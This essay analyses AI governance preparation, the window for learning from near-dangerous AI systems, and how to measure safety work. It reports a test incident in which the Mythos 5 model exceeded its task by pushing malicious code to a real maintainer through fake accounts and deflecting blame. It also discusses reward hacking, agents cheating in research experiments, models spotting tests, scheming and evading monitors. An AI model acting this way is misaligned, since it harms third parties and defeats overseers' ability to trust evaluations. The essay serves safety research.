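This uncertainty may make an international agreement harder to reach. In the experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players almost always cooperated to avoid a dangerous threshold when they knew where it lay, but cooperation collapsed when its location was uncertain. If countries negotiating over AI behave similarly, the uncertainty that Barnett gives as a reason to act early would also give each country an excuse to leave the effort to others. An agreed limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP might help even if it is somewhat arbitrary, because everyone can see who has crossed it.

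Barnett recommends five things that governments could do now:

- track AI chips, partly by requiring new ones to prove their location in order to work, and favour cloud access over direct sales to small buyers
- use export controls to keep chip production concentrated in a few places
- pay for research on monitoring devices that could withstand attack by a state
- require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and protect whistleblowers
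- begin exchanging information with rivals, above all between the United States and China

He says these steps would impose "relatively small costs today" but gives no estimate. The claim is most plausible for reporting and whistleblower protection. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend similar measures so that governments can prepare to regulate without yet doing so. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and companies very little. Barnett's hardware measures go further. Chipmakers would have to redesign their products, small buyers would have to rent computing power they might prefer to own, and some countries would be unable to build a chip industry.

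Preparation is worth its cost if:

*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that governments will need to restrain AI, *d* is how much early action raises the chance that restraint works, *V* is the value of successful restraint minus its costs, and *c* is the cost of preparing. If *p* is 10% and *d* is 20 percentage points, preparation is worthwhile when it costs less than 2% of *V*. Barnett's critics differ in which of these quantities they dispute.

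**Whether restraint will be needed.** Winter and Bullock cite the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants governments to enforce existing laws and otherwise let AI developers regulate themselves. They also cite Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urges the EU to concentrate on catching up with the United States and China in advanced technology. People who think *p* is close to zero will see little reason to prepare for restraint. But people who think there is even a small chance that restraint will be necessary to prevent human extinction should accept considerable sacrifices to prepare for it, because *V* is then enormous.

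**Whether early action would help.** In *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Toby Ord advised against trying to slow technology down. He expected that if one country held back, others would run ahead, and that the few people concerned about the long-term future would mostly alienate those they were trying to convince. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he writes only for himself and not for Anthropic, his employer. He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling chips, but doubts it could do so for decades, because secret work on algorithms is hard to detect. A few years would still be valuable, since he expects the earliest safety work to bring the largest gains.

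Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and hurt industry and financial markets. Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that safe superintelligence might remove. Carlsmith estimates these at about a 0.75% chance of death per person per year and a 0.1% chance per year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. Carlsmith thinks delay would easily achieve this at first but might not keep doing so for decades. He also reports a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that counted only the interests of people alive today and generally supported a delay of a few years at most.

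**Risks of preparation.** Carlsmith worries most that the means of restraining AI could concentrate power. Countries that wanted to be sure nobody was secretly improving algorithms would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. Even if no government ever used a tracking system to halt AI, a bad government could use it to help control who has access to AI. That risk counts towards *c*, and it is much larger for monitoring researchers than for keeping a register of large data centres.

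Carlsmith nevertheless supports "building the brakes", and the case for the cheaper preparations is strong, because they take years to put in place and most would be useful even to a government that only wanted to steer AI development. But they do less to keep the option open than Barnett suggests. None of his five recommendations would stop algorithms from improving or a company from training a dangerous model, two of the pathways he considers almost impossible to reverse. Governments would have to restrict research and training now to block those pathways, which would cost far more than the measures he calls cheap.

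## How much time is there to learn from AI systems that are almost dangerous?

If governments leave companies free to train dangerous models, a lot depends on what the companies learn before they train one. The iteration window is the time they have to learn it. It starts with the first near-dangerous systems and ends when any developer has a catastrophically dangerous one.

### Why the ends of the window are hard to place

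The start of the period for learning from almost dangerous systems depends on which failures count. In early 2025 Anthropic found partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model reward hacking on coding tasks, earning high scores without doing the work properly. If reward hacking counts as a failure that would be catastrophic in a stronger system, the period had begun by then. Someone who thinks an almost dangerous system must also deceive people to get its way would choose a later date. A model may also have a fault for months before anyone builds a test that reveals it, so people may recognise the start only afterwards.

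Nobody can find out by experiment when this period for learning ends, because the decisive result would be a catastrophe. Developers instead set thresholds for dangerous abilities and test whether a model has reached them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on two of Anthropic's models, reports that models kept getting top marks on the formal tests for two of the company's higher thresholds, so the assessments came to rely more on judgement calls.

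How dangerous a system is also depends on its surroundings. A model with open internet access can do more harm than the same model behind filters. It can do less harm once defenders have fixed the weaknesses it would exploit. The time to learn from almost dangerous systems would end sooner under Barnett's broader definition of a dangerous model, which includes models that could substantially help to build a harmful one. Outsiders may not know that this time has ended, because developers have not released some frontier systems.

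### Counting the rounds of learning

A developer learns from a near-dangerous system by training it, testing it, diagnosing any fault and working out a fix. The number of times it can do this is:

learning rounds = length of window / (time to train + test + diagnose + fix)

Suppose training takes a month, testing two weeks, diagnosis a month and the fix two weeks. Each round then takes three months, so developers could complete six rounds in an 18-month window but only one in a three-month window.

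The difference is larger than six to one, because the developer can only check a fix by training and testing another model. It can check five of its six fixes in the 18-month window, but in the three-month window it discovers that its method was faulty, changes it, and has no time to test the change.

Faster rounds can make up for a shorter window. If the developer cut each round to six weeks, it would get two rounds in three months and could check its first fix. But if it could only remove a fault by retraining the model from scratch, and this made each round nine months long, even the 18-month window would allow only two rounds. Developers can study several faults at once, and the amount of safety work they do in a month can vary, but they can't check a fix until they have a model that includes it.

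### The case for trial and error

The plan in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) explicitly relies on such rounds. Developers would train a model and audit it in many ways, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once the model passed, they would release it and keep monitoring it. If new warning signs appeared, they would return to looking for the cause.

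The argument for making this a top priority has four premises:

- Ordinary attempts to align early human-level AI could plausibly fail.
- Existing methods can probably succeed, at least under ideal conditions.
- Researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in the short term to predict which attempts will succeed.
- If a model is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique can probably reveal this first.

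If all four are true, developers should expect to need several attempts and should be able to tell when to stop. The plan's central assumption is that a fairly small number of attempts will produce a model that no longer sets off alarms, and that this model will very likely be aligned. The length of the window is then crucial, because a developer that runs out of time after one attempt can't apply what it learned to another.

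Anthropic also acknowledges that repetition weakens the tests. Each time developers retrain until the alarms stop, they select a little for models that evade the alarms. Even without this effect, a long series of failures is a bad sign. Suppose each attempt produces an aligned model with probability *a*, aligned models always pass, and the tests catch a misaligned model with probability *d*. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is:

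(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)]

Suppose a developer's tests catch 95% of misaligned models. If half of its training attempts produce an aligned model, it needs about two attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If only 5% of attempts produce an aligned model, it needs about ten, and the model that passes has a 49% chance of being misaligned. A developer on its tenth attempt should therefore suspect its training method even if the model passes.

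Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its technical approach to safety also relies on learning from weaker systems. It assumes approximately continuous progress, meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow smoothly. Developers could then test safety measures on systems only slightly weaker than the ones they worry about. But progress that is continuous relative to these inputs could still be fast in calendar time, so the assumption supports the existence of a window for learning without establishing how long it would last. If AI accelerated research so that a year's worth of effort took a month, developers could pass through every intermediate level of capability and still have very little time at each.

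Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the systems that exist before a takeoff also affect who does alignment research. If AI goes from harmless to dangerous quickly, an AI takeover never looks much more likely to the public than it did in 2022. People already worried about takeover would do most of the research, and they should try to solve the technical problem themselves. If powerful but not yet dangerous AI is in wide use for years, many alignment problems show up in ordinary products, and a much larger industrial workforce tries to fix them. The worried researchers should work on whatever industry is likely to neglect. Shlegeris had come to think, for instance, that companies would anyway use at least simple forms of AI assistance to help people evaluate other AI systems.

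On this view, the length of the window should change how researchers spend their careers. But even if the window is long, there are reasons to start on the hard problems early. If the window lasts ten years and the necessary research takes eleven, research that starts when the window opens will finish too late, and adding staff may not speed it up much. New ideas also take time to reach every developer that needs them. And industry might fix its products in ways that teach researchers very little. For example, a company could get a self-driving car to behave with a thousand small patches, none of which would help anyone align a more general system.

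### Arguments that a long window would not be enough

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a sufficiently capable misaligned system could kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to practise on weaker systems and hope that their methods still work on dangerous ones. But weaker systems have no real opportunity to overthrow their developers. Some failures might first appear in a system that has one, because only then could rebellion succeed. If so, methods that worked on many weaker systems could still fail on the first dangerous one.

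Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that the first critical try has to succeed, but thought people could still learn about alignment from earlier failures. Researchers can train weak models to be misaligned and practise detecting them. They can also stage an opportunity to escape or cause harm and see whether a model takes it. Staged opportunities are informative only if the model can't tell them from real ones, or behaves the same way in both. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest if models become good at recognising tests before they become dangerous.

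Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, argued in the same year that iterative design could fail for AI even if takeoff is slow. Iteration depends on people seeing a fault, recognising it as one and repairing it before it does irreversible damage. A common way to train a model is to reward answers that people rate highly. This removes the faults people notice, but it also rewards the model for making its remaining faults harder to notice. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp a ball from human ratings instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. The researchers noticed and corrected this, but reviewers might not notice an equivalent fault in a million lines of code. More rounds of training could then make a system look better while its hidden faults remain.

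Wentworth concluded that additional researchers should concentrate on worlds where iteration fails, because ordinary developers will probably manage in worlds where it works. This is sensible advice for a researcher, but it does not make iteration more likely to fail. Developers can also make hidden faults visible, and a longer window gives them time to improve their methods for doing so. Anthropic reports that several auditing methods can uncover facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests do not readily reveal. It also wants "red teams" that know every safeguard to build misaligned models designed to evade those safeguards. If a red team succeeds, the safeguards are inadequate, but its failure is only indirect evidence of safety because there are many kinds of misaligned model that it did not try.

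Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, called his version of the problem the "sharp left turn". He expected AI's abilities to start generalising to a very wide range of tasks. Good reasoning works in many fields, and a system that reasons badly gets corrective feedback when its plans fail. It gets no such feedback for reasoning well in pursuit of the wrong goal. Its abilities could therefore carry over to new situations even if its alignment does not. Soares compared this with human evolution, which selected people for having surviving descendants. Once people became intelligent enough to understand this, they invented contraception. If developers studied alignment only before the turn, the systems they studied would be too limited to show the problem.

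The researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that evolution is a poor guide. Human abilities grew rapidly because culture let people pass on what they learned during their lives, which had previously been lost with each generation. Evolution adjusts genes only over many generations, so it could not keep up. AI developers adjust their models directly throughout training, so they are less likely to fall behind. This weakens the analogy, but Soares's claim that nothing corrects a capable system's goals does not depend on it. The reply to that claim is that developers can correct those goals if they notice the problem and can still change the system.

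Anthropic expects its own method to fail eventually, which narrows the disagreement. The method applies to systems around the level of a human expert. A system far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might evade audits in ways no red team had imagined. By then, the company hopes to have aligned AI systems that can do research and help solve the harder problem. The lessons from the window would then have to carry over only to the next generation of systems, not all the way to superintelligence. But if the AI systems doing this research were misaligned and nobody knew, they could sabotage the work on their successors.

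### Separating the length of the window from the value of its lessons

These arguments are mostly about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Suppose a strong system would have a catastrophic fault unless somebody repairs it beforehand. Let *k* be the chance that the fault appears in near-dangerous systems in a form whose repair will still work in the strong system. Let *r* be the chance that a single round finds and repairs it if it does appear, and *n* the number of rounds. The chance that the fault survives is:

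1 − *k*[1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ]

If *r* is 30%, the results are:

| Chance that the lesson carries over (*k*) | Fault survives one round | Fault survives six rounds | Fault survives unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 85% | 56% | 50% |
| 10% | 97% | 91% | 90% |

Extending the window from three months to 18 reduces the danger by 52 percentage points in the top row but by only six in the bottom row. The larger reduction could justify a delay with serious drawbacks. People who believe the bottom row should instead work on finding methods that carry over to the stronger system, or on preventing anyone from building it. Two people can therefore agree that the window will last 18 months and still disagree about how to use it.

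Developers can gather some evidence about *k* during the window by checking whether a fix made in one generation of models still works in the next. This would not fully answer Yudkowsky, because every model they check is still below the dangerous level. But repeated failures would show that *k* is low early enough to change plans.

### A case study: Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, observed the kind of failure that the window is supposed to reveal. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, running the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real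 people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to the company's Mythos 5 model, which attempted the challenge 43 times.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to get into the network by permitted means and looked for another way in. It found a public software project whose maintainer had no connection with the test, submitted malicious code, and then created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and tried to add malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

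The test was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions put the intended solution off limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. UK AISI also thought that several of the attempts failed only because people were vigilant. Mythos 5 therefore fits the definition of a near-dangerous system quite well, since it kept deceiving people to complete its task but people could still stop it.

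Earlier tests had given little sign of how unusual Mythos 5 was. Anthropic had judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an older model, Opus 4.8. The system card (the safety report released with a new model), *Claude Fable 5*, did mention that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. But when AISI later built 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. The real gap may be smaller, because most of the Opus 4.8 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for its reasoning.

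**Replays of the attack.** Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and then added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They had the model continue the task from each version, with another AI simulating the outside world, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

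With about four added details, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than information about the harm, though not reliably. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

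When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had rewarded the model for completing tasks even when it reasoned badly, but they did not know enough about the training to check.

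Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack. In another test, it stopped in 5% of replays when researchers added evidence that the developers were real. The two investigations used different methods, but both found that facts about the victims barely affected the model once it had begun the attack.

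**Newer models.** The 100 simulated scenarios allow a comparison with seven other models. For each model, the table gives the share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not go through with an attack, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
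| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came after Mythos 5, so their better behavior could be the result of a successful learning round. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. But the newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real. A model could write that an attack is out of scope either because it respects the limits of its task or because it suspects a test.

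Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks at a rate *u* when it does not. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, testers will observe attacks in (1 − *s*)*u* of them. For Mythos 5, *u* is about 61%. If Mythos 5.1 had the same underlying rate and attacked in only 0.3% of runs because of suspicion alone, it would have to suspect a test in more than 99% of them. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, its underlying rate would be about 3%, still a large improvement on Mythos 5.

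This makes some real improvement plausible but does not establish it, because models can suspect a test without writing it down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said a test of alignment in 45% of answers, far more often than it had raised the idea unprompted. Models may also become suspicious just when a tempting opportunity appears. A model could then seem unsuspecting in many runs but suspect a test in nearly all the runs where it would otherwise have attacked.

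If better training made the difference, Anthropic should keep the method and check that it works in stronger models. If the newer models mainly got better at spotting tests, more of the same training could keep improving the results while making the tests less informative. Tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary work would help, as would ways to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down.

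Results for OpenAI's models may instead overstate how often they would attack on the real internet. Their attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But in 89% of its runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. The attack was outside Astra's instructions even in a simulation, and Mythos 5 had wrongly treated a real person as simulated.

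### How many rounds are left?

The case also gives a rough idea of how long a round takes. AISI detected the attack on 28 July. Anthropic was still analysing it at the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both organisations published their findings on 23 October, 87 days after the detection. By then AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so new models were arriving before investigators had finished explaining the fault in the old one. Developers can act on early findings, but they risk relying on a wrong diagnosis.

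Nobody knows when the window for learning from almost dangerous systems will close. It might close when AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which Lifland and colleagues think could happen before 2028. If it closed at the end of 2027, about 13 months would remain from December 2026, enough for four rounds of three months each. There would be time for only two rounds if diagnosis took nearly three months, as it did for Mythos 5, and the other steps took another three. The window could close sooner if a system became catastrophically dangerous through hacking or persuasion alone.

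## Should the time be counted in months or in safety work done?

The estimate that developers have two to four rounds left assumes that each round will take as long as it does now. If AI systems could do in a week the kind of diagnosis that took investigators nearly three months after the Mythos 5 incident, developers could fit many more rounds into 13 months. One month near the end of a takeoff might then allow as much research as a year does today.

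For this reason, *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an essay from the 2019 MIRI Summer Fellows Program, proposes measuring a takeoff by how much alignment work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, rather than by calendar time. The essay calls this measure "effective time".

### A controlled takeoff that lasts only days

In the essay's main thought experiment, developers reach human-level AI by simulating human beings in virtual environments, and the simulated people remain as well disposed towards humanity as real ones. The simulations can run faster than biological brains, so humanity as a whole works faster. At 1,000 times normal speed, the simulated people would do more than eight years of work in three days. Bostrom would class a three-day takeoff as fast, but here people could stay in full control of it. In a milder example, AI automates most programming and makes every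 computer scientist 100 times as effective.

The thought experiment shows that a short takeoff need not leave people helpless, but it leaves out the hardest problem by assuming that the simulated people are trustworthy, which we can't assume of real AI systems.

The essay suggests two units, which it calls "anecdotal", and asks for a better one. The first is the economic output that humans produce between human-level AI and superintelligence. This would count haircuts and houses along with safety research, and leave out work that AI systems do. The second is the number of AI safety papers published in that period, which would mean little once an AI system could write hundreds of papers a day.

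### A formula for useful safety work

A more precise version of the idea is:

*W* = Σₜ Σᵢ *n*ᵢ(*t*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) × *q*ᵢ(*t*)

- *W* is the useful safety work done, in researcher-months. One researcher-month is what a human safety researcher achieves in a month without AI.
- *t* is the month, and *i* is the kind of worker, such as people using AI tools or AI systems working alone.
- *n* is the number of workers of that kind.
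- *s* is their speed-up, meaning how much research each completes in a month compared with a person who has no AI.
- *q* is the share of their output that others can safely rely on without redoing it.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers working on catastrophic risks from AI at about 600 in 2025. If AI tools doubled their speed and 90% of their output were sound, they would do 1,080 researcher-months of useful work each month. If 10,000 AI agents each worked five times as fast as a person, but only 2% of their output were sound, they would add another 1,000. Raising that 2% to 4% through better checking would add as much useful work as another 10,000 agents.

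The formula gives unsound work a value of zero, but the value should sometimes be negative. If a convincing but false result leads a developer to release a dangerous system, the work has done harm and should reduce *W*.

### Six months at ten times the speed

A tenfold speed-up would turn six months into 60 months of work only if every part of the research became ten times faster. A project might once have taken ten months, with five spent reading, planning and writing code, three training models and running experiments on them, and two checking the results. If AI does the first part ten times faster, it takes half a month. The experiments still take three months on the same chips, and people still need two months for the checks. The project now takes five and a half months, which is about 1.8 times as fast as before. At that rate, six months yield about 11 months of work at the old pace,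 or less than nine if people can rely on only 80% of the results.

This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

The table shows how much work a team could do in six months, measured in months of work at the old pace, before subtracting any unsound results.

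| Share of the work that speeds up | That share becomes 10 times as fast | That share becomes 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 32 months | 55 months |
| 99% | 55 months | 302 months |

When half the work does not speed up, making the AI ten times faster again gains the team one month. Speeding up the experiments and checks would help much more. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI. In its simplified model, every task includes some decisions that are new to the AI and need human judgement, and these limit how much the whole task can speed up.

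More AI systems could run several projects at once, if there were enough chips and enough people to check the results. But they could not speed up steps that must be done in order. If a second project depends on the results of the first, it will finish after 11 months, however many agents work on it. A team with six months would complete only one such project, even though "60 months of work" sounds like enough for six.

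### What AI researchers have achieved so far

AI systems can already do some alignment research very quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, doing 800 hours of work between them at about $22 an hour. Wen and colleagues think thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

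The winning method did not work equally well elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes the same experiment, reports scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also cheated. Because the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, one agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer every time. The researchers caught the cheating and disqualified the results, but Anthropic concluded that evaluating research could become a bigger bottleneck than coming up with ideas.

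*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception and reward hacking. Teams of five AI agents invented training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and looked for those that improved several safety benchmarks without damaging the model's other abilities. For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

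The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents' methods also worked on new tests and on larger models, so the gains were not just luck. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

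Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents from a human idea did not improve the results. Yet *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published two months later, found that people played a pivotal role in directing AI research agents, especially in forming ideas. The findings probably differ because Chen and colleagues gave their agents benchmarks to improve on, whereas the later work studied the creation of new benchmarks. AI agents seem to search very well once somebody has defined success, but less well when they have to help define it.

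Even on measurable problems, the speed may not last. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. In 48 hours, an agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one two-day test. They therefore expect that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### When people cannot check the research

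Joe Carlsmith is optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment. His *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes three kinds of work by how people judge it. Some work has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. Conceptual research, such as judging whether an overall safety strategy makes sense, can't be tested this way before people have to rely on it. They can only think and argue about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record at this fairly weak.

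The share of output that people can trust, *q*, is therefore likely to differ greatly between these kinds of work. Adding them into a single total can hide a shortage of one kind, because a thousand researcher-months spent reducing measurable faults may not replace one month of sound judgement about whether the measurements are valid.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could mislead people even if the AI systems are not trying to sabotage it. Wentworth's objection to training on human approval applies here too, since the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't know to look for them. Eventually the systems may offer arguments that people can't follow. Other sciences correct such errors through later experiments, but in alignment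 the correction might come only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine many results. They imagine ten studies that each give evidence that a new AI is not scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). If each study would miss a scheming AI half the time, and the misses were independent, all ten would miss it about once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption and fail together, they would all miss it about once in ten times. The ten studies would then provide only slightly more evidence than three independent ones. Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes, and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents and the monitor that approved their code were all Claude Opus 4.8.

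Others think the limit is knowing what to ask for. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares people to a client who hires an expert without understanding what they need or what is possible, a problem that hiring a better expert does not solve. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, claims more narrowly that AI is rapidly automating the technical work, but that people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones matter. In March 2026 Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI may also bury useful discoveries in more output than any human institution can absorb.

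Carlsmith replies that people can improve their ability to check. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to supervise AI and examine its internal workings, and people could then use the best methods to judge conceptual research. This would let them trust more of the output, but they would first have to trust the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods for supervising capable AI can handle evidence with shared errors. According to Transformer, the alignment researchers it asked knew of no public test of whether a model is trustworthy enough to do safety research independently.

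### Does safety research keep up with capability research?

AI labour also speeds up the work that makes AI more dangerous. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* contrasts the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion with a second loop, in which safe AI helps people make the next systems safe, assess the risks and restrain development when necessary. Carlsmith wants the second loop to outpace or restrain the first.

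The ratio between the two can determine the total. Let *C* be the capability work that remains before someone builds a catastrophically dangerous system, *v*꜀ the capability work done each month, and *v*ₛ the useful safety work done each month. If both rates are steady, the time left is *C*/*v*꜀ months, and the safety work done in that time is:

*W* = *C* × *v*ₛ / *v*꜀

If capability research and safety research both become ten times faster, people have a tenth of the time but get the same amount of safety work done. If capability research becomes ten times faster and safety research only twice as fast, the amount of safety work done falls by 80%. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. If the same were true of all frontier developers and safety research had not sped up at all, the amount of safety work done would have halved.

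Carlsmith worries that AI will automate capability research well before it can do the corresponding safety work, partly because capability research has more metrics to optimise. But a model that cheats on coding tasks is also a poor capability researcher, so developers have commercial reasons to fix it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that alignment problems may hold back capability research, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. Both points are reassuring only about faults that interfere with the work, since a model that did excellent capability research while hiding bad goals would not slow its developer down.

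The timing of the work also matters. If the speed of safety research doubled every three months, a year would yield 45 months of work at the original pace, and more than half of it, 24 months, would come in the last quarter. Carlsmith therefore sees a possible "sweet spot" for slowing down, when AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but could not yet disempower humanity. A pause then would allow more safety work than an equally long pause earlier, which matters for anyone planning how to use a lead. But the sweet spot may be very short or may not exist, and Carlsmith acknowledges that people have good reason to doubt developers who race ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment.

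Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes this, arguing that progress depends mainly on institutional capacity, not the AI's intelligence. If so, developers that wait for better AI before building that capacity may be unable to use the extra labour that AI provides.

### The amount needed is unknown

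A commenter on *Redefining Fast Takeoff* objected that nobody can say how much work successful alignment will take. It is also hard to predict how much work people will get done, because they can become far more productive in a crisis, as they did during the Second World War. The commenter concluded that people should simply want more calendar time.

Nobody knows how much safety work alignment will take, but nobody knows how many months it will take either, so this uncertainty is not a reason to prefer months as the unit. It does mean that a developer can't cite 10,000 researcher-months of work as proof that a system is safe. The developer can still use estimates of safety work to choose between two plans, for instance by comparing what it would achieve with more checkers or with more agents.

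### Courts, legislatures and treaties

Much of what people need to do before a point of no return is political and legal work rather than research. Legislators hold hearings and votes, courts give each side time to respond, and governments have to ratify treaties. Carlsmith expects AI to help with some of this, for example by finding deals that benefit both sides or making it easier to verify that both sides comply. AI could also draft a bill in minutes, but people still have to read it, argue about it and vote. Many of the delays exist to give people time to object.

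A developer might discover a dangerous flaw in its training method in month two and use AI to find a fix by month three. If a law requiring every developer to adopt the fix takes another 12 months, it will take effect in month 15. If the point of no return comes in month six, the fix will have been found in time, but the law will be nine months too late.

### Which unit suits which decision

Safety work is the better unit for decisions about research. A developer deciding how to divide its chips between safety and capability needs to know how much useful work each option would add, and how the ratio of safety work to capability work would change. It should count work on measurable faults separately from work on conceptual problems, and use the speed of whole projects rather than how fast AI writes code. A funder can use the same estimates to decide whether to pay for more agents or for more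 people who can check the agents' work.

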